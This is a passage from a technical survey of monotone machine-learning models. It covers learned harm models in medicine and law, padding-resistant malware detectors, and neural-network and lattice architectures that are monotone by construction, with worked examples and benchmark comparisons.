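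Leaving the state as it is and checking both ends of the range is often better, because a function that first falls and then rises is highest over any interval at one of the ends. In the example, the range from 2 degrees too cold to the optimum becomes the range from 1 to 3 degrees too hot, and the larger of the harms at the two ends is the right answer. This requires a second run of the model. With several rooms, one can add up the harm at the worse end for each room, although the total may combine heat in one room with cold in another that could never occur together.

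Checking both ends of the dose range does not find the worst case for an inverted U, where a middle dose does the most harm and both ends can look safe. The modeller needs to know where the peak is, or at least how high it can be. This is why the dispute over hormone-like chemicals matters more for worst-case bounds than the fact that cold kills.

### Learned harm models

A harm model fitted to records can get the direction wrong even when the true harm is monotone. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known example from work in the 1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-learning program trained on the patient records concluded that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where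 treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. A neural network trained on the same records was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned this pattern and similar ones that nobody could see.

An obvious remedy is a monotone constraint, which prevents the model from lowering a patient's predicted risk because of asthma. Suppose that without intensive care 20% of the asthma patients and 10% of the others would die, and that intensive care cuts the figure for asthma patients to 5%. An unconstrained model predicts 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others. If one patient in ten has asthma, the least-squares fit under the constraint gives everyone the average, 9.5%. The model no longer ranks asthma patients as the safest, but its estimate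 for them is still less than half the true risk without intensive care. If every asthma patient in the records received intensive care, the records can't be used to estimate how much asthma raises the risk without it, so that information has to come from another source.

Whether the constraint is right depends on the question. It helps a hospital decide whom to admit, because that decision needs the risk without treatment. A hospital forecasting deaths under its present practice needs the risk with treatment, which is lower for asthma patients, and the constraint would hide that. It would also hide a real effect if the true relationship were not monotone. If we require predicted mortality never to fall as temperature rises and fit the model to the U-shaped data, the best fit is flat on the cold side, so the model predicts the same mortality for a freezing day as for a mild one.

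Test accuracy cannot show which case applies, because the test records usually come from the same hospitals and contain the same treatment decisions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) note in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that a monotone constraint can improve predictions on new data if it matches the underlying truth. But if the test data are biased, a correct constraint can lower measured accuracy. A constraint therefore needs support from evidence other than fit, such as a known mechanism, a trial, or records of patients who did not get the treatment.

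The justification for a monotone constraint is sometimes ethical. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) propose monotone constraints to enforce rules such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". One of their examples is medical triage, where a sicker patient should not get a lower priority than a healthier one who is otherwise the same. This rule limits how the model may respond, and it can be right even if past decisions did not follow it.

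Wang and Gupta tested the idea on 19,064 records of law students, predicting who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and scores on the law school admission test. At one test score, an ordinary neural network gave students with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than students with 3.5. Wang and Gupta suggest that the network may have overfitted where there were few examples, or that the records may have lacked a relevant variable. If, say, one large university gave all its students a 2.7, that grade would partly reveal where a student had studied. A simpler model constrained to rise with both inputs was right on 94.97% of the test cases, against 94.89% for both the neural network and the simpler model without the constraint. The constraint did not reduce accuracy here, but this was an easy test, with only two inputs, both plainly related to the outcome.

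These constraints apply with all other inputs held fixed, so they don't guarantee the same order in averages. Wang and Gupta point out that a funding model could favour poorer schools over richer ones in every state and still fund richer schools more often nationally, if the richer schools are mostly in states that get more funding. The same reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can happen to a harm function when a coarse description of the state leaves out a variable. Harm can rise with every variable in the full description while average harm falls as one of the remaining variables rises.

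Plots of one input at a time can also miss violations, because changing one input can alter the effect of another. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a data set of reoffending risk scores, with a penalty meant to make it monotone in 4 of its 13 inputs. For one person in the data, varying each of the four inputs alone showed no violation, but lowering them together raised the score.

### Malware detectors

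A malware detector is a learned harm function that takes a description of a program and scores how likely it is to be malicious. Many detectors treat some features as signs of innocence, so attackers add harmless code until the score drops. Adding code is easy, but removing code the malware needs would break it, so attackers can mostly only add features, which moves the program upwards in the componentwise order. A monotone detector never lowers its score when a feature is added. Unlike the corner argument, this argument does not require a monotone transition function.

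Some features have to be recoded to suit the order. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) give the example of an attacker who swaps one way of loading a software library for another, which removes one feature and adds a second. They merged the two into a single feature that the swap doesn't change. They also reversed the feature for digital signatures, giving a program a 1 if no trusted company has signed it, because signatures are easy to remove but hard to obtain. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) warn against features that are proportions, because an attacker who cannot remove suspicious text can still dilute it by adding other text.

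Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that a given set of modifications cannot fool is monotone after a suitable recoding of its features. The proof orders programs by the detector's score, so it shows that the recoding exists but doesn't help find it. The guarantee covers only the modifications in the set, which has to grow as attackers learn new ones.

Requiring a detector to be monotone reduces its accuracy. On data from more than a million programs, Incer and colleagues' monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6%, both with about 1% false alarms. The constraint accounts for only part of this gap, because the monotone detector also lacked about half of the features, which attackers could change too easily. Flagging any program that either detector flagged recovered most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of malware,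 with the monotone detector alone catching 56%, and padding cannot undo the monotone detector's catches. Microsoft's antivirus service has similarly used monotone detectors alongside ordinary ones since late 2018. Microsoft reports that they catch less malware overall, but that one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared several kinds of detector on 224,965 Android apps. None of the five padding attacks tested fooled a monotone detector, while the strongest attack fooled all but one of the ordinary detectors at least 95% of the time. The table gives the F1 score without an attack. This score ranges from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed malware and false alarms.

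| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotone | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets, their own design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets loses the least because it constrains only its last step. An unrestricted network first turns each feature of the app into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the detector takes the largest value across all the features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, so the total never falls, whatever numbers the network produces. The detector is therefore monotone, and it still scores slightly higher than the ordinary neural network in the table.

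Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a monotone detector cannot lower an app's score when the app has features that suggest it is harmless. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this was true of 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it could use every feature in the app.

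## Neural networks that are monotone by construction

A network that is monotone by construction needs no check for order violations after training, because no setting of its weights can produce one. The guarantee also covers inputs far from the training data. However, the network may be unable to represent some monotone functions, or may be hard to train. Researchers have known a simple construction for more than 30 years, and most later designs fix one of its defects.

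### Non-negative weights

A simple way to make a network monotone is to forbid negative weights and use activation functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU. If x ≤ y, each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum that is at least as large for y as for x, and its output after the activation function is ordered the same way. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the whole network preserves the order. The biases, which are constants added to the sums, can have either sign. Ordinary training methods still work if the program computes each weight from an unrestricted number z, for example as z² or |z|.

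With ReLUs, however, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope along a straight line can increase but never decrease. Each input is a convex function because linear functions are convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying a ReLU, which takes the larger of its input and zero. Every unit in every layer is therefore a convex function of the network's inputs.

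Many monotone dynamics are not convex. For example, water drains from a tank at a rate that grows with the square root of the level, so if an upper tank drains into a lower one, each extra centimetre in the upper tank increases the flow by less than the centimetre before. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex, and Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) show in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* that it cannot fit √x between 0 and 1 with an error below 1/8. Suppose the error is at most e everywhere. The network's values at 0 and 1 are then at most e and 1 + e. Because the network is convex, its value at 1/4 is on or below the line between its values at 0 and 1, and so is at most 1/4 + e. That value must also be at least √(1/4) − e, which is 1/2 − e, so e is at least 1/8.

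ReLU networks with no negative weights cannot represent some monotone functions, even convex ones. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that these networks cannot approximate max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers, beyond a fixed accuracy. Because no weight is negative, raising the inputs can switch a ReLU on but never off, so the slope of the output in x₁ cannot fall when x₁ and x₂ both rise. But the slope of the maximum in x₁ drops from 1 to 0 between (2, 1) and (3, 4). These networks therefore cannot represent harm that depends on the level in the fuller tank.

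One old fix is to replace the ReLU with a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is convex below its midpoint and concave above it, and with enough layers the network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes two drawbacks. The sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, so training can become very slow if the units start there. The network's output is also bounded, so it levels off outside the training data. In a harm model, predicted harm therefore stops growing when the state becomes unusually bad.

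### Minimum and maximum

A different repair keeps the straight pieces and changes how the network combines them. In 1997 Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, sorted linear functions with positive weights into groups, took the maximum within each group, and then took the minimum over the groups:

output = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ).

Maxima and minima both preserve order, so the output is monotone. The maximum lets the function bend upwards and the minimum lets it bend downwards.

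Suppose that flood damage begins when tank 1 rises above 90 cm or tank 2 rises above 30 cm, grows by one unit per centimetre, and stops at 20 units because nothing is left to ruin. Two groups are enough:

group 1: 0, x₁ − 90, x₂ − 30

group 2: 20

At (95, 40), group 1 gives max(0, 5, 10) = 10 and group 2 gives 20, so the damage is the minimum, 10. At (95, 70), group 1 gives 40 and group 2 still gives 20, so the damage is 20. Sill's weights are exponentials, so they can approach the zero weights in this example but never equal them. Taking the maximum within a group makes its danger zone a union of simpler danger zones, and taking the minimum across groups makes the overall danger zone the intersection of those unions.

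Sill proves that such networks can approximate any smooth monotone function on a box. The proof lays a grid over the box and assigns a group to each grid point s. The group contains one steep plane for each input and the constant m(s), which is the true function's value at s. At any x ≤ s, the group's output is m(s). If x exceeds s by a full grid step or more in some coordinate, a steep plane makes the group's output too high to be the minimum. The network's output at x therefore lies between the true values at the lower and upper corners of the grid cell containing x. The true value at x lies between them too, so the error is at most the rise across one cell. The proof needs a group for every grid point, much as lattice models store a value at every corner of a grid. A grid with ten points along each of ten inputs has ten billion points.

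Small monotone networks can work well. Sill predicted the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios. On bonds left out of training, the squared error averaged 3.43 for the best monotone network, 3.77 for the best ordinary network and 4.09 for a linear model. The ordinary network reached 3.77 only when Sill stopped its training early to limit overfitting. The Wall Street firm that supplied the data had not disclosed what the ratios meant, so Sill used the linear model to infer whether each ratio should raise or lower the rating. The result is evidence that monotonicity reduces overfitting, but not that the inferred directions were right.

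Min-max networks can be hard to train because only one plane determines the output at any input, so each training example adjusts only that plane. According to *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024), training often gets stuck as a result. The paper replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth versions that increase in every argument, so every plane gets some adjustment. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) smooths them with power means. For example, the power mean of 10 and 20 with exponent 10 is the tenth root of the average of 10¹⁰ and 20¹⁰, about 18.7, and it approaches the maximum of 20 as the exponent grows. Both replacements preserve order exactly, and their only drawback is that they round sharp corners. The Max-Monotone Networks of Alavi and colleagues instead pass each group's maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum.

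### Activations that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, return to non-negative weights and change the activation functions. Some units in each layer use the ReLU, max(0, z), which is convex. Others use its mirror image, min(0, z), which is concave (it bends downwards). A third set uses a bounded function, which for the ReLU clips z to between −1 and 1. Their example is x³, which is concave below zero and convex above it. With non-negative weights and only ReLUs, 32 units fit the curve hardly better than 2, while the mixture fits both halves of the curve.

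Runje and Shankaranarayana considered the bounded function crucial to representing every monotone function. Sartor and colleagues show that the other two are enough if the layers alternate between them. The clipping function shows why, since one layer of each kind can build it. For example,

min(0, max(0, x) − 1) + 1

is 0 below x = 0, equals x between 0 and 1, and is 1 from there on. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers can fit any finite set of data that contains no order violation. For each data point, their construction makes a unit in the third layer that is on at exactly those data points whose value is at least as high. The output layer then adds up the steps from each value to the next, and all of these steps are non-negative. The result covers any non-decreasing activation function that levels off on at least one side. Whether it extends to functions that never level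 off, such as the leaky ReLU (which keeps a small slope below zero), was an open question in the paper.

A surprising corollary is that making all the weights non-positive works better than making them all non-negative. An even number of sign reversals restores the order, so a network with an even number of layers is still monotone. And because

−max(0, −z) = min(0, z),

two layers of non-positive weights with a ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers of non-negative weights with the concave mirror image between them. Four layers of this kind can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain, although every activation is an ordinary ReLU.

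This version can fail to train. If the inputs are positive, as water levels are, and the biases start at zero, every sum in the first layer is negative, so all its ReLUs output zero and training has no gradient to follow. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights take either sign and choose the activation for each weight by its sign. A positive weight w contributes w·max(0, x), and a negative one contributes w·max(0, −x). For example, a weight of −2 gives −2·max(0, −x) = 2·min(0, x). Neither term decreases as x rises, so the network preserves order whatever its weights are, and the usual weight initializations still work.

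### Integrating a positive function

All these designs restrict how the parts of a network fit together. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, put the restriction on the slope instead. They let any network g with a positive output supply the slope and recover the function by integration:

F(x, z) = b(z) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, z) dt.

F increases with x because g is positive. The other inputs z can affect b and g in any way, so F can be monotone in a water level and unrestricted in a valve setting.

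The method does not extend easily to several monotone inputs. If z were a second water level, raising it could lower b(z) or the slope g, which could make F fall. This matters little for Wehenkel and Louppe, who build invertible functions of one variable at a time to model probability distributions. But a transition function usually has to be monotone in all its state variables at once.

A computer also has to approximate the integral by evaluating g at a limited number of points, and the approximation need not be monotone. Suppose g is 1 at t = 0, rises to 9 at t = 1, and is back at 1 by t = 1.2. The crudest rule multiplies x by the average of g(0) and g(x). It gives 5 for x = 1 and 1.2 for x = 1.2, although the exact integral has risen. Wehenkel and Louppe use a much more accurate rule, which needs more points the faster g can change. The proof of monotonicity still applies only to the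 exact integral, so a certificate for the program's output would need a separate bound on the numerical error.

### A bounded slope plus a linear term

Another way to leave the weights' signs free is to limit how steeply a network can fall, and then add a linear function that rises at least as steeply. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) starts with a network g that is Lipschitz with constant λ, which here means that

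|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ| for all x and y.

The monotone network is f(x) = g(x) + λ Σᵢ xᵢ. If x ≤ y, then g falls by at most λ times the total increase in the inputs, and the linear term rises by exactly that amount:

f(y) − f(x) ≥ −λ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ) + λ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ) = 0.

To make f monotone in only some of the inputs, the designer leaves the others out of the linear term.

Wherever f should be flat, g has to fall at the full rate λ in every input to cancel the linear term. The inequality therefore adds up the changes in the separate inputs, because with straight-line distance g could not fall at the full rate in two inputs at once. Then f would still be monotone, but it could not be flat in both inputs, so it could not represent harm that is zero throughout a safe region. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) also replaces the ReLU, because limits on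 the size of the weights can stop a ReLU network from reaching the full rate. Its activation function, GroupSort, sorts the values of a few units at a time, which preserves the slope because sorting rearranges the values without shrinking them.

The slope of f in each input lies between 0 and 2λ, so the designer has to choose λ in advance, and a choice that is too small makes steep functions impossible to fit. Physical knowledge can settle it. An extra centimetre of water in one of the two tanks cannot add more than a centimetre to either of them, so λ = 0.5 is enough. The law for tank 1 then splits into

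0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 20 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + (20 − 0.2x₂),

and the bracket on the right is the part that g has to learn. The limit on the slope has a second use, because it also bounds how much a small sensor error can change the prediction.

The LHCb particle physics experiment at CERN used the design in 2022 to help decide which proton collisions to keep. Physicists want to keep unusual collisions, including kinds that nobody has simulated, so they required the classifier's score to rise with features such as how far a particle travelled before it decayed. An unconstrained classifier could learn to lower the score as these features increase, because the simulated training data include extreme readings caused by detector faults.

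### Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) applies a separate learned curve at each connection, where most networks multiply by a weight, and its units add up the results. Plotting the curves shows how one value affects another. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) makes every curve increasing. The curves are splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) of a type that increases whenever its coefficients are in increasing order. The first coefficient is free, and each later one is the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive. Krasnov and colleagues report that an earlier design, MonoKAN, is monotone only for some parameter values, so its training must repeatedly move the parameters back into the allowed set.

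On random monotone polynomials with two, four and six inputs, the monotone KAN's error never exceeded 0.05, while an unconstrained KAN's error reached 16,063 with six inputs. The true values lie between 0 and 1, so a constant guess would have done far better than the unconstrained KAN, and the gap is more a sign of a poor baseline than of a benefit from monotonicity. The smoothed min-max network is a fairer comparison, and it matched or slightly beat the monotone KAN at all three input counts.

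On real data, the choice of design often makes little difference. The table gives results that Sartor and colleagues collected on four standard data sets, including COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, and the car data set, which concerns fuel consumption.

| Design | COMPAS, % right | Loan defaults, % right | Heart disease, % right | Cars, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 10.31 |
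| Min-max | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 10.14 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 8.37 |
| Lipschitz plus linear | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by sign | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 7.34 |

Krasnov and colleagues' network scores 69.6, 65.5, 89.6 and 6.7 on the same data sets, though in separate experiments. They also report 91.3% on heart disease for a smoothed min-max network, so the 75% in the table probably reflects poor training rather than a limit on what min-max networks can represent. These tasks all have a single output, and most of their inputs are unconstrained. In the loan data, the output has to be monotone in only 5 of the 28 inputs. The results are therefore weak evidence about transition functions, which have many outputs and may have to be monotone in every state variable.

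### What a network can represent and how large it must be

A design that can approximate every monotone function may still need an impractical number of units. Mikulincer and Reichman study both what networks of threshold gates can approximate and how many units they need. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In these networks, all weights are non-negative, and the last layer adds up the results.

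One hidden layer of threshold gates with nonnegative weights cannot fit every monotone data set. For example, an alarm that should respond only when there is water in both tanks must be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at (1, 1). Some gate with a positive output weight must then be off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1). If its input weights are w₁ and w₂, the sum w₁ + w₂ reaches its threshold. The larger of 2w₁ and 2w₂ is at least w₁ + w₂, so the gate is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). No other gate can cancel its contribution, because there are no negative weights, so the output at that point is above 0. Without the sign constraint, one hidden layer of gates can fit any finite data set.

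Three hidden layers and an output layer, which Mikulincer and Reichman count as depth 4, can approximate any continuous monotone function on the unit box. Earlier constructions needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. Their construction uses

(d + 2)(L√d / ε)ᵈ

gates, where d is the number of inputs, L the steepest slope of the function and ε the allowed error. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 800 gates for two inputs and 12 quadrillion for ten. That is an upper limit for the hardest functions, and ordinary networks also grow very fast when they have to approximate arbitrary functions.

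Requiring non-negative weights can make a network much larger. Mikulincer and Reichman construct monotone functions that an ordinary threshold network can approximate with a number of gates polynomial in the input dimension d, while any network with non-negative weights needs exponentially many gates even for an error just below 1/2. The functions come from Boolean circuit theory, where researchers had already found monotone functions that are much harder to compute without negation. Nobody has shown that physical dynamics or harm functions also need far more gates without negative weights, but the possibility is a reason to consider training an ordinary network and checking afterwards that it is monotone.

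For ReLU networks, Bakaev and colleagues find a cost in depth. Take a store that starts empty, changes by xₖ in hour k and can never hold less than nothing. Its level after n hours is

mₙ = max(0, xₙ + mₙ₋₁), with m₀ = 0.

A ReLU network with non-negative weights needs n layers of ReLUs to compute this exactly, while an unrestricted one needs only two. A monotone network that predicted the level a day ahead in a single pass would therefore need 24 layers. Running a one-layer model of a single hour 24 times provides the same depth.

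Monotonicity can also require more outputs. A world model often has an encoder, a network that turns an observation into a shorter list of features. Suppose an encoder with N features sorts the items of a data set into separate clusters, and k of its features are not monotone in the observation. Krasnov and colleagues prove that some monotone encoder with N + k features (at most 2N) sorts the items into the same clusters. The theorem concerns the clusters in a finite data set, so it does not imply that the dynamics are monotone in the new features.

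### Assembling a transition function

A transition function with n state variables needs n outputs, each monotone in every state variable. A designer can train n separate networks or one network with shared hidden layers. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025), which models how materials deform, uses a shared network and adds non-negative connections from the inputs to every layer. A min-max network needs a separate set of groups for each output. A monotone harm network can take these n outputs as inputs, and the corner argument then applies to the combination.

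Actions often need no constraint. For the two tanks, the levels must enter the first layer through non-negative weights, but the valve setting can enter through weights of either sign. Runje and Shankaranarayana mark each input as rising, falling or free, and use these labels only in the first layer, since all later layers must preserve order. They also allow a free input to pass through any ordinary network first. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses their layer inside a learned model of moving particles.

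A common design predicts a change and adds it to the current state. If a monotone network predicts the change, the whole model is monotone, but an extra centimetre in a tank now always adds at least a centimetre to the same tank a minute later. The model therefore cannot represent a tank that leaks. In the tank example, the extra centimetre should add only half a centimetre. The simplest remedy is to have the monotone network predict the next state directly.

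Wang and colleagues built such transition networks for two simulated systems, one with 20 state variables describing cooperating populations and one with 21 describing a chain of chemical reactions in a cell. They used non-negative weights with both max(0, z) and min(0, z) units, resetting any weight that training made negative. But to make training easier, they also added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values by a learned factor. A negative factor reverses the order, and the trained networks occasionally failed to preserve it. Requiring the factors to be positive would restore the guarantee that order is preserved, but might make training harder.

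The constraint mostly improved the predictions. After 1,500 steps, the constrained network that predicted each chemical state from the one before had an error of 27% of the size of the true state, against 160% for an unconstrained network. For the populations, the error was 51% with the constraint and 57% without it. But when the networks used the last 100 states as input, the constraint made the chemical predictions worse over long runs, with an error after 3,500 steps of 17% against 4% without it. The corner argument then also requires the sensors to supply a box for each of the 100 states.

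According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), the standard monotone designs take a fixed list of inputs and were not made for sequences. A transition network can still handle sequences by running once per step.

### Two meanings of "monotone"

Some papers on control and optimization use the word for a different property. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, call a function f monotone if

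(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y,

where the dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This says that the change in the output never points against the change in the input. In one variable it is the same as never decreasing. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) compares two ways of learning such a one-variable function, a monotone network and the slope of a convex one. With two or more variables, neither property implies the other.

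The map that swaps the contents of two tanks has the matrix

0 1

1 0

No entry is negative, so it preserves the componentwise order. But if x − y = (1, −1), then f(x) − f(y) = (−1, 1), and the inner product is −2. The matrix

1 −1

−1 1

does the opposite. For any difference (a, b), the inner product is (a − b)², which is never negative. Yet the map sends (0, 0) to itself and the higher state (0, 1) to (−1, 1), so the first coordinate falls. The corner argument fails for this map after a single step.

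A map that preserves the componentwise order still does so when applied repeatedly, but Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester point out that the inner-product property can be lost when functions are composed. For example, rotating the plane by 60 degrees has the property, but doing it twice, which rotates the plane by 120 degrees, does not.

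## Lattice models

A lattice model stores one number at each point of a regular grid over its inputs and interpolates between them, as readers once did with printed tables of sines. Each parameter is the model's output for a particular input, so the parameters are easier to interpret than the weights of a neural network, which mean little on their own. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, showed how to train such a table to be monotone. Checking that it is monotone requires only comparing neighbouring entries, but the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

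### Four stored numbers

Take the two tanks, with levels from 0 to 100 cm, and let s and t be the levels in tanks 1 and 2 divided by 100. The smallest lattice for the next level in tank 1 stores four numbers, one for each corner of the domain: a when both tanks are empty, b when only tank 1 is full, c when only tank 2 is full, and d when both are full. Multilinear interpolation fills in the rest:

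f = a(1 − s)(1 − t) + b s(1 − t) + c(1 − s)t + d s t.

The four weights are never negative and always add to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the stored numbers. For the tank law used so far, a = 20, b = 70, c = 50 and d = 100. At (60, 30) the weights are 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18, and the weighted average is 59 cm, which matches the law.

The slope in s is

∂f/∂s = (1 − t)(b − a) + t(d − c).

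This is an average of two differences, the rise from a to b with tank 2 empty and the rise from c to d with tank 2 full. If neither difference is negative, the slope is never negative. If one of them is, the slope is negative along that edge of the square. The slope in t is (1 − s)(c − a) + s(d − b), and the same reasoning applies. So the lattice is monotone exactly when

a ≤ b, c ≤ d, a ≤ c and b ≤ d.

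Gupta and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. With D inputs and two grid points for each, the lattice has 2ᴰ corners and D × 2ᴰ⁻¹ pairs of neighbours, so the check takes 4 comparisons for two inputs and 5,120 for ten. On a finer grid, the check compares every grid point with the next one in each direction.

The test is exact, whereas a ban on negative weights also rules out some monotone functions. Multiplying out the formula for f gives a polynomial in which st has the coefficient a − b − c + d. Forbidding negative coefficients would exclude the lattice with corners 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is monotone but has a coefficient of −1. When a comparison fails, the two stored numbers are themselves an order violation. For example, tank 1 might have the float switch that drains 25 cm when the level is above 55 cm, and the grid might have points at 50 and 60 cm. With tank 2 at 30 cm, the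 true next levels at those points are 54 and 34 cm, and an engineer could spot the reversal by reading the table.

Simplex interpolation, a faster rule, averages only D + 1 of the corners, which it finds by sorting the inputs. With two inputs and s ≥ t, it gives a(1 − s) + b(s − t) + dt. The monotonicity test is the same as for multilinear interpolation. For 20 inputs, Gupta and colleagues measured 750 nanoseconds per evaluation for simplex interpolation and about 12 milliseconds for multilinear interpolation. From the corner values 0, 1, 1 and 1, multilinear interpolation gives s + t − st, while simplex interpolation gives max(s, t), which ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate closely.

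### Calibrators and training

With two grid points per input, a multilinear lattice is a straight line in each input when the others stay fixed, so it cannot fit flood damage that begins at 30 cm. More grid points would help, but a calibrator usually adds fewer parameters. A calibrator is a one-dimensional curve of straight segments that transforms one input before it enters the lattice. In the flood example, the calibrator for tank 2 would stay at 0 up to 30 cm and then rise to 1 at 100 cm. A calibrator is monotone when its stored values are in order, and a monotone lattice applied to monotone calibrators is monotone.

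In one test, Gupta and colleagues used five inputs to score how well an advertisement matched a web search. A lattice with calibrators needed 57 parameters and was right 78.7% of the time. The best lattice without calibrators needed 1,024 parameters and was right 78.4% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. But calibrators transform each input separately. If the flow between the tanks grows with the square root of the difference in level, no pair of calibrators can capture it exactly, so the modeller needs a finer grid.

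Ordinary training can push neighbouring parameters out of order. The usual remedy is projection, which replaces the parameters after each update with the nearest set that satisfies the inequalities. For example, if two neighbours are 54 and 34 and no other inequality interferes, both become 44. Projection is quick for a calibrator, whose parameters form a single chain, but slower for a lattice, where each parameter appears in several inequalities and repairing one pair can break another. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a shortcut that applies each update until it would violate an inequality, then continues with only the part that violates none. Even with the shortcut, training generally ran at least ten times faster without the constraints.

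Some projection methods stop at an approximate solution, so small violations can remain. The certificate should therefore rest on comparing the saved parameters after training rather than on the projection step.

*Hierarchical Lattice Layer for Partially Monotone Neural Networks* (Yanagisawa, Miyaguchi and Katsuki, 2022) removed the need for projection. Its method scales the outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and fills in the corners from the bottom up. If l is the largest value at the corners just below, the next corner gets l + g(1 − l), where g is a fraction between 0 and 1 supplied by an unrestricted neural network. The corner values therefore stay in order whatever the network's weights are. The network can also take the inputs that need no order, such as the valve setting between the tanks, so these add no corners. This avoids many corners when a model has many action settings, but the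 state variables still require as many as before.

### Deep lattice networks

You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, stacked these parts into networks that alternate calibrators, lattices and linear layers, with non-negative weights on whatever depends on a monotone input. Each layer preserves order, so the network does too. The researchers prove that when multilinear lattices with separate inputs feed directly into another lattice, a single larger lattice could represent the result, so the layers between the lattices are essential. With simplex interpolation, a linear layer followed by two layers of lattices can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box, because such lattices can compute the minimum and maximum in Sill's construction.

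The main public test of deep lattice networks was to predict from census records whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with 4 of the 90 inputs constrained. The deep lattice network was right on 86.08% of the test cases, a sum of small lattices on 85.87%, and a min-max network on 84.63%. The deep network had 40,549 parameters and the sum of small lattices only 3,360, so depth added little accuracy here for the extra parameters. On a rating task in which all ten inputs were monotone, the two lattice models had squared errors of 1.210 and 1.211, compared with 1.345 for the min-max network and 1.394 for a ReLU network with non-negative weights. Most of the other monotone designs are newer than these tests, and some have since been compared with deep lattice networks, including the solver-checked networks of Liu and colleagues.

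### Twenty state variables

A full lattice on 20 state variables has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 corners for each output. A transition function has 20 outputs, so it needs about 21 million corner values, and checking their order takes about 210 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Training is harder, and a third grid point for each variable would raise the count to 3.5 billion values per output. Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit for one machine at not much more than 20 inputs. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) criticises lattices for the computation they require and for a rigid form of interpolation that can make the output rise in steps.

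The full lattice is often unnecessary because each output depends on only a few inputs. In a row of 20 tanks, each joined to the next, the level in a tank one short time step later depends on at most three current levels. Each output therefore needs at most 8 numbers, and the whole transition function needs 152. The smaller model works when the modeller knows which variables affect which. Over a longer step, water passes through several openings, so every tank affects every other and the saving is lost.

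When an output depends on many variables, a model can stay small by adding up lattices that each use only a few of them. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) introduced these ensembles. Fifty lattices with five inputs each need only 1,600 numbers. However, the effect of one variable can depend only on variables that share a lattice with it. For example, if harm is 1 when at least two of three tanks are high and 0 otherwise, a single lattice on the three tanks can represent it with eight numbers, but no sum of two-input lattices can.

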